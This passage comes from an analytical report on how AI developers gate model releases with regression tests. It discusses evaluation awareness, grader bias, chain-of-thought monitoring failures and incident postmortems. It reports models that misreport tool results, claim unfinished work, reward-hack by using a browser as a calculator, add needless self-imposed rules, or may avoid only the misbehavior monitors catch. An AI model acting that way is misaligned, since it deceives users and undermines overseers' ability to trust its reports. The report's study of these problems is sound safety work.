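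Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a direction for measuring how test-like other activity was. They then checked whether this direction distinguished published test questions from real conversations.

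At the best layer of each of the six models, the internal signal of being tested was stronger for a randomly chosen test question than for a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and a stronger internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. When Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of the two Olmo models and the smaller Qwen model toward the test-like side, their answers mentioned being tested more often.

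Part of the internal signal may reflect the format of exam questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested. Even so, if a model doesn't mention being tested, developers should not treat that as evidence that it hasn't recognized the test.

In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes the intermediate stages of training, the distinction was already present before post-training. It became clearer in the first stage of post-training and then changed little. If this is typical, a family built on one base model may keep its ability to recognize tests through several releases, even though no gate protects it.

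### Faulty and leaked tests

OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation in which a model shows metagaming much like one whose questions were in the model's training data. In both cases, the model has information it would not have in ordinary use.

Programming tests are especially prone to leaks because their tasks often come from public software projects. The checks used to decide whether a program works can also be wrong. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which test models on repairing real software, covered both problems.

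Suppose 60 of a test's 500 tasks have faulty checks that reject correct programs. A perfect programmer who had never seen the test would score 88 percent. A model that scores 92 percent must have passed at least 20 of the faulty tasks for a reason other than skill, perhaps because it memorized published solutions. If the developer removes those solutions from the next model's training data, its score may fall even though it programs better. A gate that uses the old score as its reference would then block the better model or give staff a reason to put the solutions back.

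GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, even when it did little reasoning. OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of the security flaws used in the test during training, which may have raised its score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program.

OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The original score had probably exaggerated Astra's skill, but the improvement over its predecessor was real. Unlike a repeat of the old test, a fresh test can distinguish an inflated score from a real improvement.

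### Graders from the same family

Many traits have no automatic check, so developers often use one model to grade another. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 Thinking to label misbehavior in later GPT-5 models. Model grading is cheap and consistent, but the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in four older families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Models from each family judged pairs of answers from all the families, making 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers, so any favoritism was toward other models in the same family.

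The Qwen and Yi judges favored answers from their own families by the same amount, 7.6 percentage points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent of the available support, compared with 54.4 percent from judges in other families. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 percent, compared with 42.1 percent from judges in other families. Comparing only the 62.0 and 49.7 percent figures would have made Qwen look biased and Yi look fair, because the Qwen answers were better.

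Gemma favored its relatives by 8.4 points and Llama by 3.4. The average was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking. The preference remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for answer length and human-judged quality.

Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family. On average, a judge gave each fragment of text about twice the probability when a related model had written it, and accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61 percent. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge could favor related models without identifying them.

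The preference is not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers after adjustment for answer quality, while two weaker Claude models hardly did. It found no preference among Llama or Mistral models for answers from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All of them favored their own answers to some degree, and 9 of the 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models also showed favoritism.

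*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it, even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of this bias.

A candidate and its predecessor may both belong to the grader's family, but the grader's bias toward writing like its own will not fully cancel out in a comparison if the grader resembles one of them more closely. A grader based on the predecessor would tend to give lower scores to any change in style, even an improvement. Training the candidate to score well with that grader would push it back toward its predecessor's way of writing.

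Grader bias could therefore stabilize a family's style without anyone intending it. The effect is probably limited, since the study of prose style described earlier found that models from one company usually fell into different groups. Developers may also use several graders, or change graders too often for any one to keep a style in place.

The order in which answers appear can also bias judges. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges chose a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases when the same two answers were swapped. Averaging the results from both orders removes the simple advantage of position, but it turns every reversed decision into a tie and can hide a real difference between the models.

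### What a gate preserves when its proxies fail

A gate that relies on model graders tends to preserve whatever the graders reward, whether or not users benefit. The problem can begin in training. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. OpenAI classed this as *reward hacking*, or earning a reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. The behavior persisted in later releases, and GPT-5.4 showed it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses, although the simulation had forecast fewer than 2.

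A release gate that relies on tests a model can recognize preserves good conduct in situations that look like tests, but conduct elsewhere depends on how far the training generalizes. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of situation, because some of the tests were much more contrived than others.

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
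| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehavior in replayed programming work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first test was the most artificial. OpenAI repeatedly revised it to tempt models into following messages from other agents, and Astra's failures disappeared. In simulated workplace software, failures fell by a factor of more than five, but by a factor of less than three with the instructions that users normally get. In replays of employees' real work, they fell by about half. We would expect this pattern if Astra had improved most in situations that resemble tests.

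The pattern has other possible causes. Some flags in the replayed work were probably false alarms, which would make a real improvement look smaller. For example, if the monitor wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of tasks for both models, the true rate would have fallen by a factor of about four, from 0.095 to 0.023 percent. The tests also measure different kinds of misbehavior, and some kinds may be easier to correct than others.

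### The dispute over flag counts

The last row of the table became part of a public argument about what it means to call a model aligned. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model" at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cited as one reason that Astra had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the two models were equally prone to such flags, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 tries.

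Critics doubted that the count measured alignment. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that Astra's awareness of evaluation makes it hard to tell whether the model is safe or behaved well only because it detected that it was being graded. In the replayed tasks, Astra expressed such awareness 9.6 percent of the time and Sol 2.8 percent.

Expressed awareness cannot explain most of the difference. Even if it had prevented all misbehavior in 9.6 percent of tasks, it would have removed only about a tenth of the flags, assuming they were spread evenly. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

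Unexpressed awareness is harder to rule out, especially given what Heidari and colleagues found. OpenAI's best evidence against it comes from a test in which Sol was shown a real transcript and a simulated one. Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 percent of the time; perfect simulation would give 50 percent. However, Astra might be better than Sol at telling them apart.

A second objection is that the monitor may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of that misbehavior the monitor catches. Astra had 47 percent as many serious flags as Sol. If the monitor was 47 percent as likely to catch Astra's misbehavior as Sol's, the two models misbehaved equally often.

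This possibility matters because OpenAI judged misbehavior in these tasks from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less revealing. In separate monitoring tests by OpenAI, a monitor that could see the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, even when it could also see Astra's actions. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, partly because Astra was worse at hiding data it had been told to smuggle out.

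OpenAI's partial answer is that a monitor can detect many highly destructive actions without the chain of thought. Deleting a database is easier to detect than deliberately doing poor research, so the fall in flags is better evidence about destructive actions than about deception. The total also hides differences between categories. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common in Astra, even though the total fell.

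Some critics found Astra's perfect scores suspicious. They argued that OpenAI might have fixed faults one at a time without removing their underlying cause, or that Astra might have learned to avoid only the misbehavior that a grader would catch. In the test with a forbidden target, a model that respects limits would make no attacks, and neither would one that recognizes the trap. The result therefore can't show which kind of model Astra is, although it does distinguish Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

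OpenAI answered some of this criticism when it revised its system card on September 9. It said it wrote several of the alignment tests after training Astra. It also said it had not built training exercises specifically to imitate the test with the forbidden target, although training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. On this account, Astra applied a general lesson to an unfamiliar situation, as a correction is meant to make a model do.

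That answer is fairly strong against the charge that OpenAI trained on the test, but weaker against the charge that Astra learned to avoid getting caught, because a model could also apply that lesson in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI acknowledged that its results need to be read alongside Astra's evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less than Sol in several kinds of work, but "more aligned" suggests a broader claim that includes how the model behaves when nobody can check.

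### Checking that a proxy still tracks its trait

Training models to pass a test may weaken the correlation between the score and the trait, so the developer has to check that correlation again in the trained models.

One check is to predict how often a fault will occur in ordinary use and then measure it after release. OpenAI did this with its simulations, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. But OpenAI used the same graders before and after release. If a grader always failed to detect a certain kind of deception, the forecast and the later measurement could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

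A developer can look for such blind spots by having people or models from other families grade a sample of the same answers. People are also an imperfect standard. Awuni and colleagues asked experts to compare 400 pairs of answers, and the two experts whose work they kept agreed on only 266. On those 266 pairs, the panel of AI judges matched the experts 57 percent of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42 percent of the time.

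To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a developer could give it two versions of the same task that differ only in their signs of being a test. If the model oversteps equally often in both, recognition probably makes little difference. If it behaves better when the signs are present, the difference estimates how much the usual score overstates how well it behaves. The developer would need to start with real tasks, since removing a few obvious signs from an artificial task may leave others that only the model detects.

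Developers can also damage a model deliberately and see whether the score falls. For example, an honesty test should detect a copy trained to deceive. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice worked this way, and the score changed only when the models answered without reasoning first. If a regression test misses a fault that developers introduced on purpose, it is unlikely to catch the same fault when it arises by accident.

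## Correction after release and the growth of the test suite

When tests miss a fault before release, developers can still learn about it from user complaints. They may then change the product and afterwards add a test to reject later candidates with the same fault. This second feedback loop is slower than the release gate, but it can correct traits that nobody thought to measure.

### What users notice

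Users find faults that testers miss partly because there are so many users. A fault that appears in one in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a small trial, but it will appear about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations after release. The developer then has plenty of evidence of the fault, but only after it has affected those conversations.

Complaints also capture some problems better than others. People rarely report invented sources they never check, and they may reward an answer that flatters them. After the sycophancy incident of April 2025, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some candidates in an "alpha" phase before launch, so that fewer people would be exposed to them without having agreed to take part. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe even small updates in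 future, including their known limitations. Users who know a model has changed can more easily connect a new annoyance with the change.

### Prompt changes, rollbacks and retraining

OpenAI first responded to the sycophancy with a new system prompt, then with a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. A developer can change a prompt within hours, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompt changes affect a model's answers less than further post-training does.

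A rollback restores the old parameters, so staff can remove the fault without knowing which change caused it. It also undoes any improvements the update made, which in this case may have included ChatGPT's better use of memory and recent data.

The latest GPT-4o still scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, compared with 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI reduced sycophancy through retraining that used a sycophancy score for each answer as a reward signal. The training target was therefore similar to the test.

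That could have made the fixed test misleading, but sycophancy fell by 64 percent on the test and, in early A/B tests, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. A model that had only learned to handle the test prompts should have improved less in ordinary conversations. Both measurements may still miss the same kinds of sycophancy if the same grader scored them.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

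When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed this decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) later said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

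GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and the company's tests showed an improvement. Users who liked the old style could still see GPT-5 as a regression because they were comparing it with GPT-4o, while OpenAI was comparing it with its idea of how a model should behave.

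OpenAI restored GPT-4o alongside GPT-5, at least for paying subscribers, without changing GPT-5 itself. But OpenAI also said that the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improvements to personality and creative work and with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Once users can set a model's warmth, a regression test would have to check whether each setting still produces the expected tone, instead of checking for a single level.

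A friendly assistant can still tell users they are wrong, so OpenAI could have restored the warmth without restoring the flattery. These changes would be a delayed feedback loop overshooting, with OpenAI first removing too much warmth and then putting some back, only if warmth and sycophancy were the same trait. Running the sycophancy test on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 under the same conditions would help show whether sycophancy returned with the warmth.

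On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13. It said the newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure may understate how many people were attached to the model. If only paying subscribers could choose it, the share among them was higher. *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (Waters, 2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in September 2025, and 0.1 percent of even half that number is 350,000 people.

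The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. After that, developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, but other users had to rely on its successors for a similar style. OpenAI removed one of those successors, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Faults outside the model

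A model's answers can also get worse while its parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes another decline to three changes in the company's programming agent Claude Code and related products.

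| Cause | What users experienced | Introduced | First corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 |
| Faulty server setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | August 25 | September 2 |
| Bug in software that picks the next word | Worse answers from some models | Late August | September 4 |
| Less reasoning by default | Less intelligent work | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
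| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | Worse programming | April 16 | April 20 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, the average score would have fallen by less than 1 point, too little for most tests to detect. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of affected requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour two days later.

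Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy protections also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

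The third fault resembles the sycophancy of April 2025, which OpenAI attributed to training changes that weakened something that had been holding it in check. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, thinking they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, which now began to affect users. Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug in that model.

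Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults with a test for stray characters, more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Six months later, users complained again, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems. These included an agent becoming forgetful, which a test for stray characters would not detect. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on April 14, nine days before the company published its explanation.

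The bug that caused the forgetfulness occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users then said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default and chose a higher one for the newer Opus 4.7. The complaints about slowness came first because users could not complain about losing the benefits of longer reasoning until Anthropic had lowered the default.

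Before adding the instruction to keep answers short, Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, staff removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

A gate that tests only new models would have prevented none of these faults. The incidents led Anthropic to add tests and to expand the occasions for testing. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that could make the product less intelligent will also get a trial period and reach users gradually.

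Some corrections have to wait for a new model. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) describes complaints about two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. During long tasks, the models sometimes set themselves extra rules and kept following them when they no longer helped. Anthropic was working on a correction for future versions but gave no date. In the meantime, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

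Complaints can also change a deliberate policy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited some of the model's help with research on language models, to prevent people from using it to develop competing systems. After complaints, it withdrew the hidden limits two days later. It still restricted this help, but said it would tell users when it blocked or redirected a request.

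### How an incident becomes a test

A rollback removes a fault only from the current version. The fault may return if the developer trains the next candidate without checking for it. OpenAI therefore began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the April 2025 rollback.

Tests of emotional reliance took longer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said such problems were hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from two new tests, one for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT and one for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

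OpenAI ran both tests on the model it was using in August and on an update released on October 3, which it had developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51 to 98 percent on emotional reliance, and from 27 to 93 percent on mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced that it would include both subjects in its standard safety tests for future releases.

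The size of these improvements is partly due to OpenAI choosing test cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 10 percent of prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a test from the older model's failures, the older model scores zero and the newer one scores 90 percent, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of GPT-6 Astra that used jailbreaks written by attacker models to defeat earlier GPT models.

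The first comparison on such a test therefore exaggerates progress. Later comparisons are fairer, because the test was not built around either model's weaknesses.

Correcting one fault may also have made the model less accurate on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 such questions, the October update answered 44 percent correctly, compared with 46 percent for the August model. Its rate of wrong answers rose from 49 to 52 percent, an increase probably too large to be due to chance.

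Tests can also become more demanding as a developer learns how a fault arises. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* identified a need to strengthen the company's safeguards in long conversations. In its standard tests, OpenAI judges only the last answer in a conversation. For GPT-6 Astra, it also ran tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model over a long exchange, and it judged every answer.

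Other tests come from users' reports. OpenAI gives new models conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Checking for the same error is a regression test in the original software sense. The broader check is also necessary because a model could avoid the old error but make a new one.

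A fault in one model can influence the testing of its successors for more than a year. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that came before GPT-5, sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. When OpenAI disabled the models' web tools in one test, o3 deceived the user 61 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model. In a similar test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to search. Sol failed to admit that search was unavailable about ten times as often as Astra.

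A new model may have to learn its refusals again in training, although a filter outside the model can stay in place. Attackers can try old jailbreaks on the new model with almost no effort, so developers have reason to test them again. In preparing Astra, OpenAI used regression tests to check that all jailbreaks found in its earlier testing periods "remain covered". It also had its latest automated attackers look for new ones, since a candidate model could block every known jailbreak and still be vulnerable to others.

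### Which failures lead to tests

A test suite built this way is partly a record of past failures, so the traits it protects depend on which failures somebody noticed and considered important. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy because it released a model so flattering that users objected. If the update had made the model only slightly more likely to agree with users' political opinions, few might have complained, and there might have been no new test.

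Publicity can also affect a developer's priorities. Waters reports that OpenAI had planned to describe its work on mental health after its next major update, but did so sooner because of what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The publicity led OpenAI to disclose the work earlier, but this does not establish that the work itself would have been slower without the publicity.

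New tests also come from sources other than public failures. OpenAI finds many jailbreaks through its own testers and outside specialists before the public knows about them. It also added tests of its models' conduct toward teenagers, which first appeared in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

A complaint does not always lead to a test. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant as a response to user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". If a developer corrects such a problem without finding a way to measure it, only further complaints will prevent it from returning.

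The way suites grow could also make models more cautious over time. A dangerous answer is more likely to become news than a needless refusal. If developers add a test after each publicized harm but rarely after an unnecessary refusal, the suite will favor caution, even if each test is reasonable. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". We would expect this behavior from a lopsided suite, but cautious training alone could also produce it.

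Developers can counteract the bias by testing for the opposite error. OpenAI measures how often its models refuse harmless requests as well as how safely they handle harmful ones, and reports that Astra improved on both.

### Tests that every model passes

In August 2025, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing its older test of forbidden content, which its recent models passed almost perfectly. A developer that stops publishing a test can still keep it in the release gate, and has a good statistical reason to do so.

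Suppose the predecessor passes all 300 prompts in an easy test, and the candidate now fails 2 percent of prompts of this kind. The candidate has about a 99.8 percent chance of failing at least one prompt in the test. On a harder test of the same size, where the models disagree on a tenth of the prompts for unrelated reasons, a 2-point drop in the pass rate would be only about one standard error. An easy test can therefore reveal a new weakness that chance variation would hide in a hard one.

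Keeping every old test raises the chance of a false alarm as the suite grows. Easy tests add little to that chance as long as good models almost never fail them. Tests with unreliable scoring add more, so they are better candidates for retirement.

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of answers to medical questions, seems to be reaching that point. OpenAI thinks random error now accounts for much of the remaining difference between leading models. On one version of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 95.5. The three models are much easier to distinguish on a newer version for clinicians, where they scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7 respectively. Gains on the newer version have also better predicted gains on tests that OpenAI holds back. OpenAI recommends the newer version for measuring progress, but it still reports the older ones.

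### Whether old tests preserve old habits

An old test can also penalize a change that the developer wants. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before any adjustment, while the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 55.6 and 56.9. A gate that used these scores would have flagged both later models as regressions.

But GPT-5.5's answers averaged about 2,300 characters, and the later models' averaged about 1,760. HealthBench gives credit for each useful point, so longer answers have more chances to earn it. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. The adjusted scores are 56.5 for GPT-5.5, 57.0 for Sol and 58.3 for Astra, so both newer models now rank above GPT-5.5, which had outscored them before the adjustment.

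The adjustment also depends on a judgment about how much brevity is worth. If OpenAI had subtracted less than about 2.55 points per 500 characters, Sol would still have ranked below GPT-5.5.

Changes in policy can make a test outdated too. Before GPT-5, OpenAI's models generally either answered a risky question fully or refused it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could, which might mean a general answer without dangerous details. A test that counted every answer to such a question as a failure would have favored refusals. OpenAI avoided this by judging whether the answer was unsafe, so a refusal and a safe partial answer could both pass.

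Jailbreak tests probably go out of date more slowly than style tests, because instructions for a weapon stay dangerous while tastes in prose change. If developers record why they added each test, their successors can check whether the reason still applies.

An old test's usefulness is harder to judge when every released model passes it. The fault may have disappeared for good, or the developer may be correcting it in each candidate before release. In the second case, removing the test would be like removing Anthropic's workaround, which looked unnecessary because it had been hiding the bug. The developer can check how unreleased candidates scored on the test. If some failed, the test is still useful.

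## How stable successive releases are, and how much gating explains

If successive models behaved alike for reasons other than gating, developers could drop many of their regression tests without much harm. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI collected unusually detailed evidence on how alike successive models are. They designed their simulation to forecast a candidate's behavior, and judging the forecasts required measuring how much each kind of misbehavior changed between releases.

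### Forecasting GPT-5.4

The researchers replay users' old conversations up to a certain point and have the candidate write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking checks each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. After the candidate is released, the same grader checks its answers to real users, and the researchers compare the rates of misbehavior before and after release.

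The sample contained about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning versions. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and registered a revised set on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. It first looked at the outcomes on April 21.

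One baseline prediction was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2, which should be roughly true if the model family is stable. This prediction did fairly well. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The median change was a factor of about 1.5, which was about the same as the simulation's median error for GPT-5.4.

The simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66 percent of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the result gives no reason to prefer it overall.

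The simulation would have scored better than the baseline on average if not for one category, in which it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would present as fact something that its own reasoning treated as untrue. This category had a large effect on the average because the scoring rule gives more weight to common faults. The registered baseline for the category was mistakenly set at 74 cases per 100,000 answers instead of 268, which at first made the simulation look better than it was.

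The table gives the rates for the nine kinds of conduct and for two kinds of harmful content that OpenAI began testing in 2025.

| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented a fabricated fact as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claimed to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
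| Misstated or invented a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claimed first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asked for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Encouraged emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Used the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reasoned that it was being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
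| Reinforced delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The faults that were common in GPT-5.2 were mostly also common in GPT-5.4. On a logarithmic scale, the two models' rates across all 20 categories have a correlation of about 0.87. Individual rates were harder to predict, since 7 of the 20 changed by more than a factor of two. The simulation was most useful for larger changes. It beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, GPT-5.4 misreported its tools' results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

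A developer still has reason to run the simulation because it can't tell in advance which rates will change. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which it used for launch decisions, predicted large changes less well than the simulation did. Across three successions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rates for nine kinds of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses occurred because both models had passed all the prompts about extremism, which left no basis for a prediction.

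### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, OpenAI's name for using the web browser as a calculator, a habit that began with GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI post quoted by Jayjader, a forum user, the habit came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release.

An automated search of simulated conversations would have found the fault before GPT-5.1's release, but the team ran that search only afterwards. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with the four models, so this one case is limited evidence that the search would find other faults. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. If that search catches any fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, a new fault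 affecting more than about 3 in 100,000 answers is unlikely.

By the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.4, it knew about calculator hacking and could measure it. The simulation forecast a large fall in the rate, but the rate more than tripled. A release gate that relied on this forecast would have recorded an improvement.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. A perfect simulation would match the real rate, apart from chance. Most of the largest errors remained in this comparison, so they came mainly from flaws in the simulation rather than changes in what users asked. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the flaws arose because the simulation generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since corrected this.

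Programming agents are harder to simulate because they read and change files as they work, so another model imitates the responses of their tools. When this model had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

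### Four releases in a row

Williams and colleagues also give rates for nine kinds of forbidden content in all four models.

| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
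| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

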